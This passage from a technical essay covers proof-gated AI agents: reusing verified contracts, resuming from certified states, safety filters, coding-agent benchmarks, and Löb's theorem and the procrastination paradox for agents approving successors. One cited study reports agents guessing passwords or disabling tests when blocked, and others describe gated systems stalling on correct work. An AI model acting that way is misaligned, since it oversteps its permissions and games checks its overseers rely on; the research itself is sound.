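Most hospitals won't know in advance which condition to choose. Fang and colleagues tested chains of functions in which each function had a contract that was adequate when the function was used alone, and the difficulty was finding one that also supported the next function.

*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes an agent that finds the right strength for a precondition by trial. In one example, a function reads four bytes from a memory address without checking that they exist. The agent first proposes the precondition that the address is not null, which is too weak because a valid address can have only two readable bytes after it. The agent then uses counterexamples from a solver to strengthen the precondition until the function passes, and checks whether each caller satisfies it.

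*Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (2026) starts from the caller, looking for library-function contracts that would make the calling program's proof succeed. Its language-model-based method solved 38 of 43 problems with general-purpose contracts and 41 with contracts fitted to how the calling program uses the library. Fitting a contract to one caller may therefore help a little, but the contract is then less likely to suit the next caller. The contracts had only passed tests, so a proof-gated agent would still have to prove them.

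When a formal contract omits something important, the caller's proof fails and makes the problem visible, but an omission in an informal contract might go unnoticed. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) replaces formal contracts with summaries written by a language model, and warns that if a summary leaves out a condition, combining it with others can amplify the error.

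### When tools or specifications change

A stored proof remains valid as logic, but its assumptions about the world can stop being true. Suppose the supplier of the new database updates its import tool, and the new version cuts names off after 40 characters. The proof for the patients script relied on the old tool's contract, so it no longer shows that the script leaves records unaltered.

The amount of work this causes depends on the contracts. If the suggester can repair the script so that it still satisfies its contract, only that script needs a new proof, because its callers relied only on the contract. If the repaired script guarantees less or requires more, the agent has to recheck every plan that calls it. A library therefore needs a record of which proofs depend on which contracts and tool versions. Running the checker again on a stored proof is quick, and safer than relying on a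 note that the proof once passed.

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a repair of this kind in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*. They had verified a Python program that splits text into words, but their definition of whitespace included only four of the 29 characters Python counts as whitespace. The new definition includes all 29 and specifies the exact Python and Unicode versions it applies to. Their procedure for such repairs also requires rerunning everything that depends on the definition.

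If the goal of one of their trees moves slightly, Tedrake and colleagues suggest shrinking the old funnels until they all lead into the funnel for the new goal. This is much faster than certifying the funnels again, but the tree may then cover fewer starting states.

Frequent changes can erase the gain from reuse. If updates during the migration forced the hospital's agent to re-prove all three scripts four times, it would need 15 hard proofs instead of three. It would then finish 38 percent of the time, barely more than the 36 percent without a library.

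### Familiar plans

A library can also influence which plans the agent proposes. Suppose the hospital's agent has a certified script that moves doctors' letters as scanned images. A new script could also make the letters searchable, but it would need a hard proof with a 0.95 chance of success, while the old script needs only a check with a 0.99 chance. An agent that proposes whatever is most likely to pass the gate will choose the old script. That plan can pass because the gate requires only that no record is lost or altered. Tedrake and colleagues openly accepted a similar trade-off, giving up on finding the best path and settling for certified paths that are good enough.

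There is little direct evidence of how strong this effect is. The closest comes from Zhai and colleagues, who reused advice instead of proofs. They asked two models to write and prove specifications for 31 short programs in a language with altered operators, where a minus sign might mean addition. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 19 programs with advice drawn from earlier verification work, and on 15 with either the rules alone or the rules plus generic advice of the same length. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 16 with the specialised advice, 17 with the rules alone and 18 with generic advice. These differences could all be due to chance.

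On one program, Luna with the specialised advice proved a claim that covered only inputs of zero or less, while its other two attempts covered the full range. The reverse happened on another program, so the advice may not have caused the difference. The advice did seem to increase spending. DeepSeek reached its spending limit in 23 of its 31 attempts with the specialised advice, compared with 14 in each of the other two conditions.

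## Resuming from the last certified state

An agent that finds no proof for batch eight can keep the seven batches it has already moved, save the current state, and search again from there, perhaps the next day or with a better suggester. If it started with a certified plan for the whole migration, it can also continue with the rest of that plan whenever it fails to certify something better. Saving progress makes a long task much less work to finish, while keeping the old plan as a fallback changes what the agent ends up doing if it never finds the proofs.

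### Starting over or keeping progress

Suppose that after every failed search the hospital restores the old database, and the agent starts again from batch one with new scripts and new proofs. Let E(n) be the average number of searches it needs to certify n batches in a row. It first has to certify n − 1 in a row and then search once more. With chance 1 − p that last search fails and the agent is back at the beginning, so

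E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(n).

Since E(0) = 0, this works out at

E(n) = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^n = (1 − p^n)/((1 − p)p^n).

An agent that keeps its progress after a failure needs 1/p searches per batch on average, or n/p for all n batches. At p = 0.95, it needs about 21 searches to finish 20 batches, while an agent that starts over from the first batch after each failure needs about 36. For 100 batches, the averages are about 105 and 3,360. At an hour per search, that is a little over four days compared with 140 days.

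The agent gets most of this benefit even if it saves its state only occasionally. Saving after every b batches splits the task into n/b shorter tasks, each taking E(b) searches.

| When the agent saves its state (100 batches, p = 0.95) | Average number of searches |
|---|---|
| After every batch | 105 |
| Every 5 batches | 117 |
| Every 10 batches | 134 |
| Every 20 batches | 179 |
| Every 50 batches | 480 |
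| Never | 3,360 |

If saving is slow, it is better to save less often. If copying the database takes an hour, as long as a search, the total is 205 hours when saving after every batch and 137 hours when saving after every five.

Both formulas assume that every failure is due to chance. If no search can prove one of the steps, neither agent ever finishes. The restart formula also assumes that the agent loses its proofs along with its progress, though it can often keep them. A script that correctly moved batch 3 yesterday will probably do so again today, and the agent can recheck the old proof in moments. Starting over takes a lot of work only if the proofs are lost or depended on something that has since changed.

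The idea goes back at least to *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds subassemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

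Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch. But if each part carries a 1 percent chance of an interruption, nine in ten of Hora's attempts at an assembly succeed, whereas Tempus finishes only about 44 watches per million attempts. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. The restart formula gives about 2,000 (2.3 million parts against 1,170). Simon's estimate is higher because he counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, the average loss from an interruption, although most attempts run to the full ten. He didn't want anyone to take the number seriously. His point was that complex forms can evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms.

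Hora's method depends on subassemblies that stay in one piece when he puts them down. A half-moved hospital database may not be like that.

### Continuing with the last certified plan

Some tasks can't be put down at all. A car keeps moving while its computer searches for a proof. Control theorists have a design for this case, the predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed so that engineers could use untrusted learning programs to control machines. In its simplest form, which assumes a perfect model of the machine, it works like this:

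1. The learning program proposes an action.
2. The filter looks for a plan of N steps that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, keeps the machine within its limits throughout, and ends in a safe set. From any state in the safe set, a known controller can keep the machine within its limits forever.
3. If the filter finds such a plan, the machine takes the plan's first action, and the rest of the plan becomes the backup.
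4. If the filter finds none, it looks for a plan that is one step shorter. The backup is always such a plan, so this search can't come up empty.
5. If the filter keeps failing to find a full-length plan, the backup runs out after N steps. By then the machine is in the safe set, and the known controller takes over.

A planning problem is recursively feasible if having a solution now guarantees that there will be one after the agent takes the current solution's first action. Once the agent has taken the first action of an N-step plan, the other N − 1 actions start from the machine's current state, stay within the limits and end in the safe set, so they solve the shorter problem. The full-length problem may have no solution, because Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that the known controller keep the machine within its limits, not inside the safe set. If the controller does keep the machine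 in the safe set, the filter can add one of the controller's actions to the end of the backup, which makes the full-length problem recursively feasible as well.

In a test of the filter, a simulated pendulum had to learn to swing itself upright without going more than five degrees past the top. The safe set consisted of states in which the pendulum hangs almost still, so every plan had to include a way back down. After eight practice runs, about 30 seconds in all, the pendulum reached the top without having broken any limits. The same learning program broke limits when it ran without the filter.

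Real models are imperfect, so the full version tightens the limits on later steps of the plan to leave room for error. In the pendulum experiment, the limits were about 38 percent tighter by the end of a 20-step plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that if the model's error is small enough for the chosen tightening, and the filter finds a plan at the start, the machine stays within its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability. They later warned, in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), that even small departures from the assumptions can make the filter fail. To recover, they add a second planning problem with softer limits, which always has a solution and steers the machine back to states where the original filter works.

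For a proof-gated agent, the same design replaces a fixed fallback with the rest of the last certified plan. Suppose the hospital's agent has a certified plan to move everything, with doctors' letters as scanned images, and the result is worth W = 10. The agent then looks for proofs, batch by batch, that it can make the letters searchable, which would be worth V = 12 if it managed this for every batch and nothing extra otherwise. The expected value is

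W + p^n × (V − W).

This is the formula for decay toward the default, except that the expected value now decays toward W, the value of the last certified plan, instead of the value of doing nothing. The chances of finding each proof still multiply, so for 100 batches at p = 0.95, the agent has a 0.6 percent chance of finding them all. If only the complete searchable migration counted, an agent that started with no plan would average about 0.07. The agent with the plan averages 10.01, because a failed search leaves it with the scanned letters and a finished migration.

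This doesn't help the agent find its first plan. The theorem assumes one exists at the start, and the hospital's agent still has to certify a complete migration plan before it can rely on it. But it can choose the plan that is easiest to prove and look for improvements later.

Where the plans have to end also matters. The pendulum's backup plans all lead back to hanging still, so a filter that never found another full-length plan would keep the pendulum safe but make no progress. The hospital could choose a safe set containing only the untouched database and the finished migration. That choice also removes the reason the agent had to refuse step one in the earlier two-step example (unfinished −5, finished +10, untouched 0).

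Now suppose that the agent has a proven and costless way to undo step one. It can certify the plan "take step one, then undo it", which is worth exactly 0 and therefore passes. The plan looks pointless, but after step one the agent can search for a proof that finishing beats undoing. At p = 0.95 it finds one 95 percent of the time and averages 9.5. Nothing in the proof concerns the suggester. The agent must really undo the step when the search fails, though, so its fallback has to change as it goes along. (Fallenstein and Soares set a formal condition for the case in which an agent passes a fallback on to a successor.)

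### What has to stay true while the agent waits

A saved state is useful only if it still exists when the agent returns to it. If hospital staff edit patient records during a stall, the proof for batch 3 describes an outdated version of the database, and the agent has to check that its later steps can still rely on that proof. The agent can tolerate occasional losses of saved progress. If one failed search in ten wiped out all progress, 100 batches would take about 138 searches on average, compared with 105 if no progress were ever lost.

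Sometimes the agent doesn't know what state it is in. Suppose the connection drops just after it sends a script to the new database, before any reply arrives. If the script ran, running it again might enter every prescription twice, and if it didn't, going on to the next batch would leave a gap. The agent needs either a way to check whether the script ran or a script that is safe to run twice.

Waiting also has to be safe. During the stall, the hospital's doctors have to search both databases, and each day adds to the risk of a mistake. A saved state doesn't reduce that risk. If the hospital can't tolerate the delay, the agent needs a certified plan it can carry out without finding any more proofs.

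Finally, the remaining steps must still be provable from the saved state. In the dead end described earlier, two patients in batch 3 share a number, and the agent discovers this only at batch 12. The state after batch 11 is certified and intact, but an agent that kept only that state would search from it forever. It needs a state from before batch 3 and permission to go back to it. Redoing the nine batches takes only about nine or ten searches, even if none of the old proofs still apply. Deciding how far back to go is harder. Here the failed proof gives a clue, because the missing fact is about patient numbers. Without a clue, the agent may have to try one earlier state after another. Restoring a saved database also can't undo an email or payment that the agent has already sent.

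### Twenty requests in a row

The best evidence so far on how well an agent works on top of its own checked results comes from coding agents that use no proofs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) reports tests on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and works on the code left from the previous one. Hidden tests then check the new feature and everything that should already work. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the code passed. In the paper, "verified" code has passed these tests but has not been proved correct, so it could still fail on an input that the tests don't try.

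On average, the ten models ended with code that passed every test in 51 percent of chains, ranging from 39 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. They completed fewer than two in five chains without a failed request or broken feature along the way. The risk of a first failure was about 3 to 6 percent per request, depending on the model, and did not fall as the chain went on. If h is that risk, (1 − h)^20 is within three percentage points of each model's share of faultless chains.

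That agreement is weaker evidence for the product than it seems, because Cuadron and Gupta estimated h from the same chains. It mainly shows that the risk is about as high near the end as near the beginning. Even this is slightly surprising, because the chains differ greatly in difficulty. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 44 of them and all ten completed 46. The chains still faultless after 15 requests should therefore be mostly easy ones. If the risk stays level even among those, it probably rises within each chain as the code grows.

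The models eventually repaired only 14 to 33 percent of the tests that failed, mostly within one or two requests. To find out how an undetected failure affects later work, the researchers also measured how often the next request failed from different starting points. The table shows the three models for which they made every comparison.

| Share of next requests that failed | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
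|---|---|---|---|
| After a request that passed its tests | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After an undetected failure | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Same requests as in the row above, on the developers' correct code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| After a failure that the model repaired when told of it | 5.7% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| After a failure that it was told of but did not repair | 22.7% | 28.2% | 25.0% |

The first two rows overstate the harm, because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder anyway. After the third row corrects for this, broken code accounts for about 9, 15 and 19 percentage points of the failure rate, and for Fable 5 the difference could be due to chance. After a repair, the next request failed about as rarely as if nothing had gone wrong, although the failures that the models repaired may have been milder. Each additional unrepaired failure roughly doubled the odds that a later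 request would fail, though the requests with many earlier failures came from chains that were already going badly.

Models succeeded on the next request about as often when building on their own verified code as when building on the developers' code. Across 11 models, the success rate with their own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. This comparison comes closest to resuming from a certified state, because the models retried each request until its tests passed. It gives some support to the assumption that p stays the same as certified work accumulates. But the comparison leaves out 9 to 22 of the 140 projects, depending on the model. If they were left out because the model never got its own code to pass, an agent that required certified code before continuing would have stalled on them.

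Retrying also helped less than the formulas for independent attempts predict. With eight attempts at each whole chain, the models completed 71 percent of chains at least once. If every chain had a 51 percent chance per attempt, eight attempts would complete more than 99 percent. Repairs showed the same pattern. When the only feedback was that verification had failed, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30 percent of their failures after one round and 54 to 59 percent after eight. At a steady 30 percent per round, they would have repaired 94 percent.

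These figures give a rough estimate of what a gate could achieve. The two models had a first failure at about 5 percent of requests. If a gate caught every failure, and the models repaired 54 to 59 percent of them and stopped at the first one they couldn't repair, they would get stuck at a little over 2 percent of requests and finish somewhat more than 60 percent of chains. Without a gate, they completed a third of chains without a failure. An agent that keeps its progress would need about 21 attempts on average (n/p), but that figure doesn't account for failures that no retry can fix.

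Starting a new conversation on the same broken code brought no improvement, but telling the agents after every failed request that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the code, raised average completion from 51 to 59 percent. The agents couldn't get this information from their own tests. They ran tests before 97 percent of their submissions, but code that passed those tests still failed the hidden ones 8.3 percent of the time, barely less than the 8.6 percent for all submissions.

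An agent can also break something that worked before. An AI judge attributed 44 percent of first failures to this, and what broke was usually a feature the agent itself had added for an earlier request. A proof-gated agent avoids this only if its contracts also specify what each script must leave unchanged.

### The price of stopping without evidence

Other coding systems do have gates, but these require evidence such as test results and reviews instead of formal proofs. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent mark its work as reviewed or done only if it presents fresh evidence that a program can check against the current version of the code. In the paper, "proof" refers to this evidence and doesn't imply that the code is correct. In 1,800 runs with injected faults, work that looked fine but failed hidden tests got through an ordinary loop 31 times, a version that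 had a reviewer but didn't enforce the review 14 times, and the gated system twice. Most of the errors in the unenforced version therefore came from ignoring or skipping an available check.

Requiring certification can severely reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a single program, the gateway, records all progress. The gateway accepts a report only if the identifiers of the task, the code and the report all match its records. Each system had 30 minutes per task to fix real bugs from open-source projects. An ordinary coding agent fixed 14 of 20, an agent with an independent reviewer fixed 11 of 19, and LoopSkill fixed 7 of 19. The gateway accepted none of LoopSkill's 19 runs as finished, so even the seven correct repairs remained officially incomplete.

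Bookkeeping problems caused most of these stalls. In eight runs the report or its identifiers didn't meet the gateway's requirements, and in six the system failed while setting up the task. Three runs stalled as in the dropped-connection case, because the system couldn't confirm what had happened to a message it had sent and refused to send it again. The other two broke a rule or a start-up procedure. The study is small, and the researchers stopped it early after seeing interim results, so the comparison of repair rates is only suggestive. The fact that none of the 19 runs finished is harder to dismiss. Zhao and colleagues would keep the checks strict but have ordinary software fill in the identifiers, so the language model no longer has to copy them. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock avoids some of these problems because it writes the statement to be proved itself.

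Deng's gated system, which stalled in 928 of 1,050 runs, was built to resume interrupted work. It keeps its entire state in one file, and every step starts a new session that reads only that file, so a crash loses at most one step. But the system finished none of its 750 runs on real software bugs, each limited to ten minutes. Saved progress could do little to help, because an audit had rejected most of the plans at the start. In a smaller trial, the audit also blocked 7 of 35 runs that would have produced correct work.

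Many stalls end only when somebody removes the obstacle, and agents are often slow to ask for help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs that they could not complete alone, for example because the code folder was read-only. In 98.6 percent of the runs that needed outside help, the agent had seen enough to know it needed help, typically within the first ten steps. In a third of these runs it kept going until its 80 steps ran out, and some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests along the way. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human cut the share of runs that ran out of steps from 34.0 to 6.7 percent.

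One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool, so the researchers gave it a monitor that recognised evidence of a blockage and prompted the agent to review the remaining work. After they restored the environment, the model completed 21.8 percent of tasks with the monitor and 7.6 percent without it. The handover notes were often incomplete. Nearly all named the obstacle, but 35.7 percent only partly described the agent's progress and checks, which the next person needs to know to continue. A proof-gated agent could attach its accepted proofs to show which steps were safe to build on, but it would still have to explain what it had tried at the step where it stopped.

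## Certificates that depend on the agent's own later proofs

The plan "take step one, then undo it" leaves out the search that the hospital's agent will run before it undoes anything. To certify what it will actually do, the agent must prove that any action it later accepts a proof for will be at least as good as undoing step one. This requires proving that the statements its verifier accepts are true. Löb's theorem (1955) severely limits what an agent can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, and more search doesn't help because the proof the agent needs doesn't exist.

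### What the agent has to prove about its successor

Fallenstein and Soares work through the general case. The successor is whatever makes the next decision. It may be a rewritten program, a second agent, or the same program a moment later, and the argument treats all of these alike. The present agent checks proofs in a theory T, and the successor checks them in a theory T′. Each has its own fallback. The agent is considering an action, a, that puts the successor in charge, and it has to prove in T that a is at least as good as its own fallback. The proof has four steps:

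1. The value of a is the average value of what the successor will do, taken over everything it might observe. (The full formula adds a term for the chance that the successor never gets to act, for example because somebody switches off the server.)
2. Whatever it observes, the successor either follows its fallback or has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good as its fallback. The agent can prove this by examining the successor's code.
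3. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, then it is. The successor therefore always does at least as well as its fallback.
4. A successor that always followed its fallback would do at least as well, on average, as the agent's present fallback. With steps 1 and 3, this gives the target theorem for a.

Step 4 is a condition on the successor's fallback, which the two-step migration illustrates. If the fallback is to leave the records where they are, it is worth −5 after step one, less than the 0 of an untouched database, so the condition fails. If the fallback is to undo step one, it is worth 0, exactly the minimum required, so the condition holds. Soares gives a version for cases in which installing the successor may fail. Suppose installation fails 2 percent of the time and leaves the hospital at −5. The successor's fallback must then be worth at least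 0.1/0.98, or about 0.10, to offset the risk. Undoing step one is worth only 0, so the agent has to refuse.

Step 3 is the main difficulty. The designers already believe that T is sound, or they wouldn't have built a gate around it, but the agent has to use only T to prove that T′ is sound.

### Löb's theorem

The obvious choice is to let the successor use the same theory, so that T′ = T. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. It applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check:

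If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

Here φ can be any statement. T can establish its own reliability about φ only if it also proves φ itself.

The proof uses the self-referential sentence L, "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose T proved L. Then T would also prove that it proves L, because checking a proof is a computation that can be carried out in T. Together with L, this would give a proof of φ. This reasoning can itself be carried out in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ". By assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together, these give "if T proves L, then φ", which is L. So T proves L, and therefore φ.

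Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. If T proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it has proved its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. So if T′ = T and T could carry out step 3 for every statement, T would prove everything, including that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The gate would then approve any action.

With a consistent theory such as ZFC, the standard version of set theory, the gate works but step 3 fails. The agent can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if the successor is its own unchanged program. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle.

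In the migration, φ would be "finishing is at least as good as undoing". If the agent found a proof that it could rely on its later proof of φ, Löb's argument would turn that proof into a proof of φ itself, and the agent could then certify the whole migration at the start. The agent needs the trust argument only when it has to begin before φ has a proof, and in those cases the argument is unavailable.

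### Seven rewrites and no more

The simplest repair is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC. T1 is T0 plus, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T0 proves φ, then φ". T2 adds the corresponding axioms about T1, and so on. All of these theories are consistent if it is consistent to add to ZFC the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal (a very large kind of infinite set) exists, which is the usual assumption for proving ZFC itself consistent.

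An agent that starts with T7 can carry out step 3 for a successor that uses T6, which can do the same for one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the successor uses T0, and the argument can't justify an eighth. The agent can't avoid moving down a theory by leaving its program unchanged, because the unchanged program would use T7 again, and T7 can't prove T7 reliable.

This limit behaves differently from a low chance of certification. Suppose an agent must hand over to a new successor several times, and each search for the necessary proof has an independent 0.95 chance of success.

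| Handovers needed | One search each, no limit from the theory | Two searches each, no limit from the theory | Starting from T7, unlimited search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 | 66% | 98% | 0% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 0% |

When the theory sets no limit, an eighth handover lowers the chance only slightly, and a second search makes up for most of the loss. But an agent that starts from T7 cannot justify the eighth handover in this way.

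The hard stop is predictable, so designers who know that the task needs 20 handovers can start from T20, or from T1,000,000 to be safe, since one rule generates all the extra axioms. Chance failures would then be the tighter limit. Fallenstein and Soares still find this repair unsatisfying, and for an agent with no fixed horizon it clearly is. Someone has to guess the number of handovers in advance, and each successor can prove less than its predecessor.

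### A sequence that doesn't run out

Fallenstein had found a more promising sequence in 2013. It consists of infinitely many sound theories, each of which proves the next reliable, so T0 can approve T1, T1 can approve T2, and the agent never runs out of theories. However, each theory proves the next reliable only for statements that something holds for every number ℓ, where a computer can decide each case separately.

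"The AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ" has this form if a computer can simulate the environment. So does "no record is missing at time ℓ". But "every record eventually reaches the new database" does not, because at any given moment a missing record might still arrive later. Adding a deadline gives the claim this form, since a computer can settle "every record is in the new database by midnight on 31 March" by running the simulation up to that point. An agent can therefore keep approving successors indefinitely for guarantees that nothing bad happens, or that the work is done by a certain date, but not for an open-ended promise to finish.

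The target theorem compares expected utilities, which may depend on the whole future. Fallenstein and Soares bring it into the right form by discounting, which gives later steps less and less weight so that the weights have a finite sum. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the weights after the eighth step add up to 1/256, so later events can't change either total by more than 1/256. If an action were worse than the fallback by 0.01, comparing the first eight steps would be enough to detect it. "At least as good as the fallback" is then equivalent to an endless list of finite comparisons, each of which a computer can check. Fallenstein and Soares state that an agent can approve successors on this basis, but they omit the details of the proof.

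### The button that never gets pressed

If a theory proved itself reliable for every statement, the harm would go beyond letting a few bad actions through. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent whose goal is for somebody to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button, which is its fallback, or wait, which leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step.

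An agent that trusts its own later proofs can fall into the procrastination paradox. Suppose its goal is for somebody to eventually press a button. It reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. Either way the goal is met, so waiting is at least as good as pressing. The agent has a valid proof of its target theorem, so it waits. The next step is identical, so it waits again, and nobody ever presses the button.

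The agent's certification chance is 1 at every step, but its certified progress stays at zero. It also does worse than its fallback, which would have pressed the button at once. If the agent stalled, somebody could notice the missing proof, but here the log would contain only accepted proofs. If the hospital's agent reasoned the same way, it could certify every evening that leaving batch eight until tomorrow loses nothing, and the batch would stay in the old database permanently.

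Each proof shows only that waiting is fine if the next step is fine. The proofs form an induction without a base case, so no number of them establishes that the agent ever presses the button.

An agent that uses ZFC presses the button because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that waiting is good enough, so it takes its fallback. An agent that uses the descending theories also presses it. If it starts from T7, it can certify at most seven waits. It can't certify another wait once it reaches T0, so it presses the button by the eighth step. The same limit stops the agent from rewriting itself indefinitely.

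A deadline has a similar effect. If pressing the button counts only up to step 100, waiting at step 100 is worth nothing, so no sound theory proves that waiting is as good as pressing. The agent may still waste 99 steps. Discounting removes that delay too, because if pressing is worth 1 now and 0.9 at the next step, waiting can't match pressing now. It still allows useful delays. If waiting one step got the hospital a better tool that raised the value of the migration from 10 to 12, the discounted value would be 10.8 and waiting would pass. Such gains can't justify waiting forever, since utility has an upper limit and the discount weights shrink towards zero.

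Requiring each step to be strictly better wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1/2 at the first step, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third, and so on. Each delay is then an improvement, but an agent that always delays never presses the button and gets nothing.

### Why a Gödel machine struggles to improve itself

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, requires his machine to prove that a rewrite will bring more utility than leaving the program as it is. If the machine leaves the program as it is, it continues to search, so the comparison includes every rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber therefore concludes that any rewrite that passes is globally optimal. His theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent.

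The machine can't prove that assumption, and Fallenstein and Soares argue that this undermines the comparison. In their terms, a Gödel machine is a proof-gated agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. To prove a rewrite better, it has to put an upper limit on the fallback's value. But as far as the machine can prove, its theory might be inconsistent, and a machine with an inconsistent theory could accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore can't rule out that its fallback is perfect, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better. Schmidhuber also gives a version in which a rewrite only has to be no worse than the fallback, but the rewrite would still have to match a fallback that might be perfect.

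This objection has exceptions. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program is running a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A rewrite that starts pressing the lever immediately earns as much as possible, so no fallback can do better, even by luck. Outside such simple settings, a machine can rarely prove that a rewrite is the best possible.

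Schmidhuber was not worried by the limits of provability. He argued that humans can't do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. The Löbian obstacle is an awkward case for that view, because people who believe the machine's axioms are sound can conclude that an identical successor is safe, while the machine can't derive that belief from its axioms. An agent that falls back on a fixed plan, such as its last certified one, avoids the machine's second difficulty, because it can prove the plan's value without knowing whether its own theory is consistent.

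### Why a store of results has to keep the proofs

Löb's theorem also affects how agents use results that they didn't prove themselves. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine that may perform an action once it has verified a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same theory and reports when it has proved A. The machine can conclude from the report that A is provable, but inferring A from its provability takes the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem blocks. The machine therefore has to fetch the proof and check it line by line before it may act, even though it knows how the check will turn out.

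The same applies to a library of certified subplans. A note that the prescriptions script passed last month shows at most that a proof exists, so an agent whose gate requires the statement itself has to recheck the stored proof. But Weaver points out that a proof can be astronomically long even when a short proof shows that it exists, and no agent could check a proof that long.

His first remedy is to change the gate's rule so that whenever a proof of A permits an action, a proof that A is provable permits it too. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the agent only acts as if A were true and never concludes that it is. Its designers allow this because they believe the theory is sound. A library could then discard the proofs and keep reliable records that they existed. The agent could still join subplans, because if A and "A implies B" are both provable, then B is provable too.

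Two cases remain. In the first, an agent may prove that for every n it could prove batch n safe, yet be unable to prove that all batches are safe. It can write out each proof if there are 20 batches, but not if the stream of records is endless. In the second case, it may prove "A is true or A is provable". Either half would permit the action, but the agent can't tell which half is true.

Weaver handles both with a new predicate, "assertible", which means roughly that a statement has a perfect justification. His axioms let the agent infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. A theory with these axioms proves that all its own theorems are assertible. If the original theory of arithmetic was sound, the extended one never proves a false statement of arithmetic or that such a statement is assertible. The designers then let "A is assertible" permit whatever A permits.

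Handing over the power to act is harder, because the first agent has to approve every judgement that the second might make, without seeing any of them. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. He also constructs an endless chain of agents that do act. Each agent's licence contains a number one lower than its predecessor's, but the numbers have no definite values, so the countdown never visibly ends. He describes this solution as nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists. It also seems to allow procrastination, because activating the next agent counts as acting, so each agent could have a licence to activate another while none of them does the work.

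### Replies that change the reasoning

Some later work replaces proofs with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to its best alternative. The agent needs to know how it will make its later choices, but it doesn't need to predict them.

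Demski and colleagues present their results as sketches and acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. In their most realistic theorem, each modification can change only one later decision. The agent must also be able to estimate the value of its best later choice without knowing what that choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. A proof-gated agent that adopted this approach would have to act on estimates and would lose the guarantee of doing at least as well as its fallback. Using probabilities also doesn't automatically prevent procrastination. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

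Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, changes the logic instead. He lists what the proof of Löb's theorem needs, including self-referential sentences and the principle that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Standard logics of knowledge meet these conditions and also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, so they lead to contradictions for agents that can refer to themselves. Ahrenbach drops the principle about believing one's own beliefs. In one of his two logics, an agent that believes a claim merely considers it possible that it knows the claim. This may suit human-like belief, but it offers little to a proof-gated agent. The principle holds for ordinary formal proof, because if a theory proves something, a computer can check the proof, and the theory can prove that the check succeeds. Designers can't drop the principle without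 giving up that kind of proof.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't easily solve the problem either. In principle, an agent could check every possible proof of a statement up to the limit, and so either find a proof or establish that its successor won't find one. But this means doing the successor's whole search in advance, and with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^1,699 strings of 1,000 symbols. A short general argument would avoid that search, but it can meet the same obstacle, because Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs of bounded length. Critch also showed that two programs that can read each other's code, and that cooperate if they can prove that the other will, can use the theorem to find the proofs they need.

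### Long tasks that need no self-trust

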